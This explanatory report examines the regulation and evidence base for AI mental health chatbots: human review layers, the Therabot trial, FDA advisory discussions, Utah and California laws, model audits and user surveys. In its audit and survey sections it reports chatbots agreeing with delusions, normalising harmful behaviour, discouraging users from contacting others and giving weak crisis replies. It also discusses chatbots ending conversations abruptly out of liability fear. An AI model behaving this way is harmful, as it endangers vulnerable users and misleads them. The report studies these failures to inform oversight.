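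The layer flagged 92% of the risky conversations and raised a false alarm in 15% of the safe ones. It caught only 57% of the individual messages that a psychologist had marked, partly because the standard was strict and a single psychologist's doubt was enough. A missed message also matters less if the layer has already flagged an earlier one. The first flag usually came on time, but the average delay was almost two messages, and a user who mentions suicide just before closing the app may not send two more.

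Most of the improvement in the chatbots' replies came from making weak responses stronger. Without the layer, GPT-5-chat ignored or dismissed the risk in an estimated 1.6% of cases, but its response was incomplete or too weak in 32%. With the layer, incomplete or weak responses fell to 6%. The estimated rate of overreaction rose from 4% to 5%, but that difference is too small to be sure of.

These results may not carry over to real users. Areias and colleagues acknowledge that people in a crisis may be more ambiguous and inconsistent than simulated patients. Three-quarters of the test conversations contained risk. Far fewer would in an ordinary service, so false alarms would make up a larger share of what reviewers see. The layer also assesses each conversation separately, so it can't detect that someone has sounded worse every night for a week, as a supervising clinician could.

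Since the design never alerts a person, a service that follows this view would have to send every confirmed risk to a clinician as well as to the model. The gate would then also determine which risks reach the clinician, so if it wrongly cleared a message as a joke or an exaggeration, the clinician wouldn't hear about it.

### What the Therabot trial tested

The Therabot trial, which Heinz and colleagues published in 2025, is an example of close supervision with real participants. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list. Depression scores fell by about six points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by fewer than three in the waiting-list group. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more with Therabot.

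Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, told the FDA's advisers in November 2025 how it was supervised. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), he said a classifier looked for signs of a crisis and triggered options for getting help. People also reviewed all messages in near real time and assessed a participant's risk when necessary.

The 28 interventions mentioned earlier equal roughly one per thousand messages, or one for every four participants. Supporters of this view can fairly argue that approving every reply in advance would have delayed about a thousand exchanges for each one that needed a person. But the 28 cases don't show that reading a sample would have been enough, because the staff found them while reading everything.

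The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with attentive staff, and it had no group that used the chatbot without them. This matters most for safety, because without the staff, 13 inappropriate replies would have gone uncorrected and participants who mentioned suicidal thoughts would have had only the automatic options. A company that removes the reviewers, or has them read one conversation in twenty, can't claim the trial's safety record for its own product.

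Twenty-eight interventions among a hundred people probably explain little of such a large average fall in symptoms. Even so, the trial can't rule out an indirect effect. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, told the same meeting that people use digital treatments more when they have some human contact. The trial's use of a waiting list for comparison is another weakness. The advisers doubted that this was a good comparison for such studies, since people on a waiting list get nothing and almost any regular attention might do better.

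### The FDA advisers and the disappearing clinician

The FDA asked its advisers to discuss a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a language model, for adults aged 22 or over who aren't in therapy. In the scenario, a doctor has diagnosed a patient with major depression. The patient keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software, so the doctor prescribes the chatbot for the patient to use alone at home.

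The advisers saw benefits, including earlier treatment and better access in rural areas. Most of the safeguards they discussed involved the prescriber. Before prescribing, a clinician should examine the patient thoroughly, partly to rule out causes such as substance use or a metabolic condition, and agree with the patient on what to do if symptoms get worse. The prescriber should be able to see how the patient is using the chatbot. The app could have a single button for reaching help and remind users of its limits. The advisers also wanted trials to count how often the software missed a danger.

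The FDA then asked about versions with less and less involvement from a clinician. The table follows the meeting's minutes.

| Version of the product | What a clinician does | How the advisers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Diagnoses, prescribes and can follow the patient's use | Useful, with substantial risks; testing should begin under clinician oversight |
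| Over the counter, for people already diagnosed | Made the diagnosis at some point | Only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use and a reliable check of the diagnosis |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression itself | Nothing | Substantially greater risk; current AI can't reliably rule out other conditions or detect suicidality |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating several conditions | Nothing | The highest risk of all |

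For children and adolescents, the advisers wanted continuous clinician oversight even of a prescribed chatbot, and they were strongly uncomfortable with over-the-counter sales.

The product changes along with the clinician's role in this table. The last two versions diagnose as well as treat, which is harder, so the advisers' growing concern isn't purely about supervision. The second version is the cleanest comparison because the diagnosis and treatment stay the same, and the advisers became more cautious there too.

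The advisers left open whether supervision should be permanent. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) describes a stepwise process that moves from clinician-supervised to semi-autonomous use as the evidence allows. The advisers also suggested that trials might have to show that an autonomous version works as well as one with human involvement. A developer could run such a trial, and a regulator would learn more from it than from another comparison with a waiting list.

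The meeting did not settle who should be responsible for harm. One adviser, Dr Clarkson, asked whether it would be developers, clinicians or patients. Jacobson replied that it should mainly be the developer when the tool directly causes the harm, though misuse by others complicates matters. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that in practice deployers usually carry the liability, because technology companies have no equivalent of malpractice arrangements. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that companies would use FDA authorisation to protect themselves against claims.

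The dispute continued after the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The paper proposes rating a device on two scales, one for what it does and under whose supervision, and one for how serious the consequences of an error would be. In October, the telehealth trade group ATA Action called for manufacturers to be accountable (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). Many deployers of such products are telehealth companies, so the group's position may also suit its members.

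### The TEMPO pilot

The nearest thing to an official test of supervised AI therapy in the United States is an FDA pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). A company can normally offer a device for treating patients only after the FDA has authorised it for that use. In the pilot, the FDA agrees not to enforce certain rules against a particular company (known as enforcement discretion), so the company can offer the device first and collect the evidence while patients use it.

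The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires that a device be intended for use alongside "clinician-supervised outpatient treatment" and not pose a potential for serious risk. Companies can offer the device only within ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that began in July 2026 and pays for measurable improvements in health. They may ask the FDA to waive the usual research rules on informed consent and ethics review. However, Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* says that ACCESS providers must obtain enhanced consent from patients before using a TEMPO device.

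Selection for the pilot is a much weaker endorsement than authorisation. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for these uses. Companies must share their data and are expected to apply for authorisation later. Jacobs and Bernstein, in *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a presentation by two FDA officials, add that taking part doesn't indicate whether the FDA will authorise a device.

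*4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) lists four participants as of 21 August 2026, two of them in behavioural health. The FDA was still considering applicants and had room for about ten companies in each of four clinical areas, so the list may have grown since.

SonderMind's product is a smartphone app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety, for use alongside therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reports that it is not for people experiencing suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. Becker's names Limbic and Cadence, a blood pressure company, as the participants using generative AI, but not SonderMind.

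Limbic's product, Unpacked, goes much further because the AI conducts the therapy. Patients have scheduled 20-minute CBT sessions with a voice agent by telephone, including by landline. They can also call to check in at any hour, according to *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market. Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail patients over 80. The rollout began on 27 August 2026.

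Software checks what the patient says and, if the words suggest danger, sends the patient to a human instead of to the language model. The design by Areias and colleagues lacks this step. Otherwise the model drafts a reply, and other software checks the draft before the voice agent speaks it. Clinicians review each patient's progress and the content of sessions, receive safety alerts in real time, and can change the treatment or take over.

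The published test results for these components are modest. Innolitics reports that the risk detector had an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and this score means about 90 mistakes of either kind for every 100 risky messages the detector correctly flags. The score doesn't show how many of the mistakes were misses, and Limbic may have improved the detector since. The exclusions also help less than they seem to, because a patient who isn't suicidal on joining may become suicidal in the sixth week.

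In a randomised study of 227 volunteers, 22 clinicians rated session quality from transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the sessions. They rated Limbic's system above both an unmodified language model and human therapists. But each volunteer had only one session, and none reported being at risk of self-harm, so the study does not show whether patients recover or how the system performs in a crisis.

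Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked the FDA's list of 1,614 AI-enabled devices on 29 September 2026 and found no generative AI product with full authorisation for a mental health condition. Moen's company sells a mental health app, but anyone can check the list, which may have changed by December. In July the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but it is not conversational AI. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the first language model cleared to deal with patients directly succeeded because its makers kept the model out of the decision. Makers of a therapy chatbot can't easily do the same, because the conversation is the treatment.

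### What "supervised" would have to mean

The obvious objection to this view is that "supervised", like "human oversight", can mean very little. A service could be called supervised even if its clinician has 800 patients and only glances at a weekly chart of their symptom scores.

At the advisers' meeting, Dr Liran asked how to stop companies from meeting a "human in the loop" rule with too few staff. Chase Chick, whose company has licensed counsellors step in when its app detects a problem, said that regulations must require enough professionals for the number of users, and that licence holders should be held accountable if they can't keep up. This would put more of the blame on the clinician than on the company, as rules that require clinicians to approve replies can also do.

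More alerts don't solve the problem either. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the advisers that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts. If a developer makes its classifier more sensitive, the software may therefore flag more dangerous conversations while clinicians act on fewer of them than before.

Providers have a financial incentive to increase caseloads. In Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, says that ACCESS pays fairly low rates, set almost on the assumption that providers will use technology to cut costs. He also says that the company can support many more patients because it is less limited by the supply of clinicians. Payment by results gives Limbic a reason to treat people well on average, but less reason to pay for a clinician at night, because one badly handled crisis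 hardly changes the average.

Limbic set up its own medical group to employ the supervising clinicians, so the developer and the deployer are effectively one business. This closes part of the gap in responsibility, because Limbic can't blame a separate clinic for being short of staff. But it also means the clinicians who might report a fault in the software work for the company that makes it.

Patients may find it hard to tell who is looking after them. Limbic's announcement says "a clinician remains responsible for every patient". Its page for medical groups that might refer patients, *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO*, says the company will enrol those patients "in your physician's name". A patient could reasonably conclude that their own doctor is following the calls.

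A service can answer the objection only by publishing details that others can check. The table compares what a service would need to disclose with what Limbic said about Unpacked in its launch announcement.

| What a service should disclose | What the announcement says |
|---|---|
| How much of each conversation a clinician reads or hears | Clinicians review "session content"; it doesn't say whether this means recordings, transcripts or summaries |
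| How soon they do so | Not stated |
| How many patients each clinician supervises | Not stated |
| How quickly a clinician responds to an alert, including at night | Alerts arrive in real time; no response time |
| How often the software misses danger in real conversations | Not stated |
| What the clinician can do | Adjust the treatment, take over, and escalate an immediate risk |
| How often clinicians have stepped in | Nothing yet, as the service had not started |
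| Who answers for a missed danger | A clinician is responsible for each patient; it doesn't say what the company answers for |

Limbic may have given the FDA much of this information, since it submitted more than 100 pages to join the pilot, and a launch announcement is an unlikely place for response times. But a patient or a referring doctor can't judge the supervision from documents that only the regulator sees. Any well-run service would also need several of the missing figures for its own staffing.

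The Therabot team has disclosed more about the points that matter most: how much the staff read, how soon, and how often they stepped in. A commercial service could make a good case without matching that level of attention. Its staff could read a tenth of the conversations, provided they also read a random sample of the unflagged ones and the service published how often they found a danger the software had missed.

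TEMPO could produce some of these figures. The FDA suggests that companies report adverse events and new risks at intervals such as every six months, and Medicare plans to publish each ACCESS provider's results in a public directory. But caseloads and response times aren't on the FDA's list of helpful information for applicants, and a directory of average results wouldn't show how long a suicidal patient waited for a call.

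## The view that fully automatic chatbots should be allowed

The fourth view is that the law should let people keep using chatbots for their mental health without a clinician, and let companies offer fully automatic chatbots designed for this purpose. Its supporters compare a chatbot with what the user would otherwise have, which is often no care at all.

### People who get no other care

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein et al., 2026) cites figures showing that nearly half of US adults with a mental illness received no treatment in 2024. More than 163 million Americans live in areas with too few mental health providers. The worldwide median is 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, according to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026).

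Chatbots are much easier to reach. The National Law Review cites a survey in which about half of US adults said they used chatbots as of February 2026, and a quarter said they used them daily. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) cites an earlier, nationally representative survey of more than 1,800 people, 24% of whom had used a language model for mental health needs.

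Laws that require a clinician don't increase the number of clinicians available. If a state closed a fully automatic app with 50,000 users, local therapists would have no more free appointments. Some users would join a waiting list, some would turn to a general-purpose chatbot, and some would do nothing. Jefferson Moss, a Utah legislator, made a similar point about the shortage of professionals in Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025). He called the prospect of a "therapist in your pocket" exciting, though he also worried about sensitive data and deceptive practices.

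Many users say chatbots help them. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, cite a study of people aged 12 to 21 in which 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those found the advice helpful. They also cite a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. These are users' own judgments, and people who disliked Replika had probably stopped using it.

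### What people tell a machine

Some people will tell a chatbot things they won't tell a person. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. When asked why they had turned to AI, 62% said they didn't want to burden or worry someone, and 53% feared judgment or misunderstanding. Fewer said they couldn't afford professional support (31%) or couldn't get it soon enough (29%).

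Of these people, 71% were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. For them, being able to speak openly is a stronger argument for chatbots than access to care. However, the survey listed more interpersonal reasons than practical ones, which may have influenced the result.

About one in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that if they went into hospital, nobody would look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's. Miers and Yeh give the example of aviation workers, whose certification can be at risk if they get treatment. They also argue that users speak more freely because chatbot companies generally don't contact the police.

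One argument against some kinds of human oversight, including monitoring messages after they are sent, is that users who fear being sent to hospital may stop mentioning suicide if they know a clinician may read their conversations. The clinician would then miss the risk because these users had not mentioned it.

The survey also shows why others want more oversight. Among participants, 16% used AI as their only support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Taking the chatbot away would remove their only support, but without supervision, nobody may notice if they get worse.

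### Who should bear the cost of mistakes

People who would allow fully automatic chatbots disagree about what to require of developers in return. In one version of the view, a company may offer a chatbot without a clinician but is responsible for it as a product, so it must test the chatbot, describe it honestly and compensate anyone injured by a defect. The reasoning is that only the developer can change how the chatbot behaves, and it earns money from each additional user. Having to pay for injuries also gives it a financial reason to prevent them.

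Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, argued in 2026 that chatbot companies should face less liability. They think current regulation assumes these companies must prevent suicide, which no company can always do. If a company could be sued over any conversation that someone later links to a death, it will choose the reply that looks safest in court. It may refer the user to 988, the US crisis line, at the first sign of distress, or end the conversation.

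Miers and Yeh say that these replies can shame or frustrate people, especially those who already know about the crisis line and wanted something else. They point out that Question, Persuade, Refer, a standard suicide prevention method, builds trust through conversation before referring anyone. They also expect liability to discourage companies from improving how they detect suicide risk, because that work could expose them to more claims. As a precedent, they cite social media companies, which they say responded to regulatory pressure by restricting discussion of suicide and pushed people into places with less support.

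They therefore suggest that legislators consider protecting developers from liability with a law similar to Section 230, which largely protects US online services from claims over what their users post. They also favour public funding for tools that detect suicide risk. They accept that crisis lines and traditional care are essential for some people, particularly those in acute crisis.

Miers and Yeh's prediction about incentives is plausible, but they don't give an example of a chatbot company that ended helpful conversations because of liability. Fear of claims could also discourage companies from ending conversations, since a company that cuts off a suicidal user may face a claim for doing so. Miers and Yeh acknowledge that companies could still be blamed for blunt replies. The comparison with Section 230 is also weak, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product, not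 from another user.

A general liability shield would protect careless developers as well as careful ones. Legislators could instead protect only companies that do specified safety work. Utah has done this, but for a narrow set of claims.

### Utah's HB 452

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, took effect on 7 May 2025. Moss sponsored the bill, which passed unanimously. It covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist, but only if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would believe that it can.

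The law excludes tools that only send scripted output, such as guided meditations. It also defines generative AI as producing unscripted output with "limited or no human oversight", so the law probably doesn't cover a service in which a counsellor approves every draft. Whether it covers a general-purpose assistant depends on what a reasonable person would believe about that product.

A company that supplies a covered chatbot must make it disclose that it is AI before the user's first conversation, again if the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell users' messages or identifiable health information, and may share them only in limited circumstances. It must label any advertisement in a conversation and may not use what someone writes to choose which product to advertise. For example, it may not show a user an advertisement for a sleep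 aid because they mentioned insomnia. The state can fine the company up to $2,500 per violation.

None of these compulsory duties covers how the chatbot should respond to a suicidal user. Crisis procedures appear only in an optional part of the law, which gives companies a legal defence if they write a safety policy, file it with the state and follow it. They must also keep records of matters such as the models and training data they used. Among other things, the policy must describe how the company:

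- involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot
- tests it before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist
- responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm
- lets users report harmful conversations
- arranges regular, objective reviews, which may be internal
- puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit

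A company can meet these conditions without a clinician reading any user's conversations. Therapists help design and review the product, and the chatbot then operates on its own.

The Utah Legislature's codified text, *Mental health chatbots*, limits the defence to actions under two subsections of the state's professional licensing law. This is narrower than one summary in the National Law Review, which calls it a defence to "violations of the law". The version of those licensing rules in force since July 2026, *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct*, includes practising a licensed profession without a licence.

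The defence could therefore help a company that the state accuses of practising therapy without a licence. It wouldn't protect the company from a fine for failing to disclose that the chatbot is AI, or from a negligence claim by an injured user. The protection Miers and Yeh have in mind would be much broader.

### What companion chatbot laws require when a user mentions suicide

California approved SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) on 13 October 2025. The law covers companion chatbots and, according to Built In, excludes chatbots used for customer service, business operations or productivity. A general-purpose assistant is hard to classify because the same person may use it for both spreadsheets and company.

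California's *Business and Professions Code section 22602* prohibits an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include showing users who express suicidal thoughts a notice that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says these duties fall on whoever makes the chatbot available in California, whom it equates with the deployer. For a typical companion app, the developer and deployer are the same company.

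The main check on operators is self-reporting. The California Legislature's *Companion Chatbots*, a version of the bill with a summary, says that from 1 July 2027 operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports. People injured because an operator broke the law can sue. Legislators had earlier replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted some products. The bill lost some support because of these changes, according to a California Legislature analysis.

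Miers and Yeh describe California's law as requiring companies to halt conversations about mental health unless they have such protocols. They fear that rules like this will lead chatbots to refer users automatically and end conversations abruptly. The law requires a referral, but it doesn't require the chatbot to end the conversation. A chatbot could give the hotline number, ask whether the user has a plan and keep talking.

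Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues had a similar preference when they ranked six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The most popular reply acknowledged the user and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed about immediate connection to a person, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. The preference for crisis resources or a human handover was weaker among people with suicidal thoughts in the past year, and it almost disappeared among those with two or more signs of high risk.

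A referral alone may not achieve much. AI had suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of participants, and nearly all of them thought it should, but they were no more likely than the other participants to report contacting a professional afterwards. The odds of contacting a trusted person were about twice as high when AI had suggested a friend, relative or peer. The suggestion may not have caused this, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has mentioned having one.

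### An audit of nine models

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested how unreviewed chatbots respond to people with different mental health problems. They created 30 imaginary users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or approval for a risky plan. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 conversations in all. The researchers told the model to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

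Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the worst. The other models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 70B. Scores were worst for users with psychosis or mania and generally worsened as conversations went on. A kind reply could do harm if it reinforced the user's particular problem, for example by agreeing with a delusion.

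The winning model had also played the users, including in its own test conversations. The team therefore tested it again with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its score rose to 1.9, still below every other model's original score, but the team didn't repeat this test for the other models.

To check the scores, 27 doctors rated individual exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the automated scores at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 correlation between one doctor and another. The automated judge therefore agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor would, although the doctors agreed only moderately with each other. None of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. One psychiatrist rated whole conversations and agreed well with the automated scores, but he had helped design the study. Another of the study's leaders works for Microsoft, which funded the doctors' ratings and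 makes Copilot, a chatbot the study didn't test.

The companies behind all nine models have since released newer ones. These may do better, since newer versions in the audit were generally safer than older ones, though Grok was an exception. The team also tested the models through the interface for software developers, without the extra safeguards or memory that a consumer product may have.

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues audited 41 models in *Curbside Chatbots* (November 2026). They collected 35,055 answers to questions about treatment for 19 cases, each told by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Many models gave clinicians something like a colleague's opinion and gave caregivers and patients simpler, more cautious advice. Because experts often disagree about the right treatment, the study has no answer key and can't show how often the advice was wrong.

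### Chatbots compared with therapists

Scholich compared seven chatbots with 17 licensed therapists on two scripted scenarios, one about a family conflict over a relationship and one about depression that led to suicidal thoughts. The therapists typed replies to the same messages the chatbots received. They also read and commented on conversations with three of the chatbots, without knowing which chatbot was which.

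The therapists asked the user to say more an average of 6.6 times, compared with 3.4 for the chatbots. The chatbots made an average of 7.4 suggestions, compared with 3.0 for the therapists, and wrote more than three times as many words. The therapists liked how the chatbots acknowledged feelings but thought they gave advice before learning enough. One therapist compared a reply to the work of a trainee eager to help.

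The chatbots did worst in the crisis. Only three of the seven gave a specific number to call, and two of those did so two messages after the user disclosed suicidal thoughts. The therapists also criticised the chatbots for not asking whether the user had a plan or the means to carry it out. They wanted firmer instructions, such as telling the user to go to an emergency department. That may be good crisis care, but some of the people surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues turned to AI to avoid that kind of response.

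Scholich concludes that general-purpose chatbots are unsuitable for mental health conversations, but the evidence is now old. The study tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet, which have all since been succeeded by newer models, and the companion products Replika, Pi, Character.ai and Chai, all in the versions available on 1 May 2024. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so a chatbot or therapist that asked a good question never got an answer. For someone who can't get an appointment, a search engine, a friend or no help at all would be a more relevant comparison than a therapist.

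### What users with suicidal thoughts report

The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues asked people about their own experiences of using AI. The team based its questions on themes from 230 Reddit posts about using AI for support during mental distress. Of the 202 people who answered, 52% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

Three-quarters said their conversations with AI were often or very often helpful or relieving, and 3% said they were often or very often harmful or destabilising. But when asked about particular AI behaviours, 54% recalled at least one that could encourage harm: treating a harmful behaviour as normal, discouraging the person from talking to others, or reinforcing a belief with no basis in reality.

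People who had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits as everyone else, but more of these harmful behaviours, more reliance on AI and more harmful experiences. Of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 19 had encountered at least one of the harmful behaviours. How often people used AI for support made no clear difference. Of the 107 people who considered it very important that AI help them stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 61% said it did so often or almost every time.

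These answers depend on memory and on how each person interpreted the AI's words. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether AI made people's mental health worse or whether people whose mental health was already worse had different conversations. It also didn't distinguish between chatbots. Some answers probably describe models that companies had already replaced, but there is no way to tell which.

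### Why neither kind of study gives a rate of harm

The audit and the survey have different weaknesses, so the points on which they agree deserve more weight. Both found more trouble among people with more severe problems. Both also linked excessive agreement with the user to bad results, and in the survey no other behaviour was more strongly associated with negative outcomes. The case for fully automatic chatbots is therefore stronger for mild problems than for psychosis or suicidal thoughts. But a rule based on this distinction would have to identify people who are seriously ill, and people can use a general-purpose chatbot without any assessment.

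Neither kind of evidence can replace the other in estimating how often harm happens. A simulated test shows exactly what a chatbot wrote, but it involves no real users who could be harmed. Its results also depend on the mix of users the researchers chose. Six of the 30 profiles in the audit had psychosis. If twelve had, the average score would probably have been worse, even with the same chatbots.

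Users can describe effects that a simulation can't produce, such as feeling calmer or calling a friend, but their answers depend heavily on the question. The same survey could support a figure of 3% or 54%, and both are percentages of people, not conversations. Volunteers who already use AI for support are not a random sample of users, and anyone who died after a conversation could not take part. Even an accurate count of bad outcomes would not show how many would have happened without the chatbot.

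OpenAI's figure of about 1.2 million people a week counts users at risk, so it doesn't show how often chatbots give harmful replies. If one in 1,000 of those users received a harmful reply, about 1,200 people would be affected, compared with about 12 if the rate were one in 100,000. The published studies can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

Finding out would take a random sample of real conversations, an agreed definition of harm, follow-up of the users, and a comparison with similar people who didn't use the chatbot. Companies hold the conversations, so outside researchers would need the companies' cooperation as well as users' consent.

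The lack of a known rate of harm is also a problem for Utah's legal defence, which expects a company to test that its chatbot poses no greater risk than a licensed therapist. Simulated conversations can reveal dangerous replies before release, but they can't establish that comparison. A company would need to know how often its chatbot harms real users and how often therapy harms similar patients.

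## What human review and human support add to safety

The four views disagree partly because a person can help a chatbot's users in two ways. A reviewer can stop or correct a harmful reply, and a supporter, such as a therapist who phones every week, can help the user persist with treatment and get better. A clinic can provide either one alone. For example, the therapist may never read a transcript, and a reviewer may work without the user's knowledge. Proof that one works is therefore weak evidence that the other does.

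### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a counsellor might approve a draft that congratulates a user on stopping lithium, even though the user's file mentions bipolar disorder. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the software didn't prompt them, as when a supervisor leaves a worrying conversation unread because the software sent no alert. Commission errors are the main risk when staff review messages before they are sent, and omission errors are the main risk when a service relies on software to flag conversations.

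The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A counsellor faces a similar choice if approving an AI-written draft takes one click and rewriting it takes two minutes.

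People also defer to software more when its answers are harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Explanations from the software don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Replies to people in distress are especially hard to check, because a good reply depends on the user's history and there may be more than one good reply.

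Reviewers get tired even when they distrust the software. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* cites older research in which highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. As a chatbot improves, its errors become rarer and the reviewer's job gets duller. The paper therefore argues against reviewing every reply. That conclusion suits Grow Therapy, which runs the coaching chatbot described in the paper and employs three of the paper's five authors. The 30-minute figure may be too pessimistic for a counsellor who is editing drafts and talking with a user, since that work holds attention better than watching a screen.

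### Counsellors who send AI drafts

In the HAILEY trial, published in 2023, Sharma, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 300 volunteers from the peer-support platform TalkLife to write replies with or without an AI assistant. The assistant, HAILEY, suggested phrases to add or replace in the volunteer's draft. Replies written with its help scored 19.6% higher on an automatic measure of empathy. Among volunteers who said they found it hard to give support, the gain was about 39%.

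The volunteers wrote in a study interface, not to people on the live platform. An empathetic reply can also be unsafe, for example if it endorses a dangerous plan. The trial is evidence that AI can improve what people write, but it did not test whether people catch an AI's mistakes.

Koko, another peer-support service, tried AI drafts on real users. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to support about 4,000 people, with humans supervising the messages. He reported that recipients rated these messages higher than ones people had written alone, and that response times halved. Koko soon withdrew the feature, and Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write the messages.

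Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in, that users knew about it, and that the work was exempt from the usual rules on informed consent. Critics objected that a study of people seeking help should have had an independent ethics review. The dispute matters for any service that uses review before sending, because even after a person approves a message, there is still the question of what the recipient should know about who wrote it. Morris also didn't say in his announcement how many bad drafts the supervisors had stopped.

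A much larger deployment began in March 2025 at a WhatsApp crisis hotline in India. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied how counsellors there used an AI "copilot". Counsellors could ask it for a draft at any point in a conversation, then send, edit or discard the draft.

Over seven months, 108 counsellors using the copilot sent 94,209 messages. They substantially edited the copilot's draft for 27,778 of them (29.5%). For the rest, they either barely changed the draft or rejected it. The study doesn't separate the two, so the share of drafts sent almost unchanged is unknown.

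The edits show that many counsellors were paying attention. They removed a question in 55% of the edited messages, removed a statement of empathy in 33%, and made the message more specific in 17%. However, Pham and colleagues sorted the edits by style and content and had no category for dangerous advice. A counsellor could cut an unnecessary question but miss a hint of suicide in the same conversation.

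Counsellors disagreed about the copilot in high-risk cases. Of the 56 who answered a survey, 68% agreed that it helped to keep clients safe. Agreement was 45% among those with less than six months' experience and 86% among those with more than three years. 20% said it helped most in suicide or self-harm cases, while 14% said it helped least in those cases.

Some counsellors said the copilot acted as a check on their work. One said it had flagged that a client's husband was absent from the story, which changed the counsellor's whole view of the case. But more than half of the 20 counsellors interviewed worried about losing their skills. Losing them could eventually weaken human review, because counsellors who rarely write replies from scratch may get worse at recognising poor ones.

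Pham and colleagues suggest that asking counsellors to approve complete drafts may save time but make them less engaged. Software could instead offer a safety flag or a single empathetic sentence and leave the rest to the counsellor. HAILEY worked in a similar way.

Two smaller studies show how reviewers' confidence can shift. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), a training experiment, one participant began to question herself after reading the AI's more "well-rounded" alternatives, while experienced participants sometimes rejected its advice as unsuitable for high-risk cases. *CAIA in Practice* (2026) describes a four-week field test with email counsellors, whose trust fell quickly when the AI made errors. Less trust could make counsellors check more carefully or abandon the tool. The test can't show which response followed, because it measured whether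 counsellors accepted the tool and used trained students as clients.

### Therapists who audit records with AI

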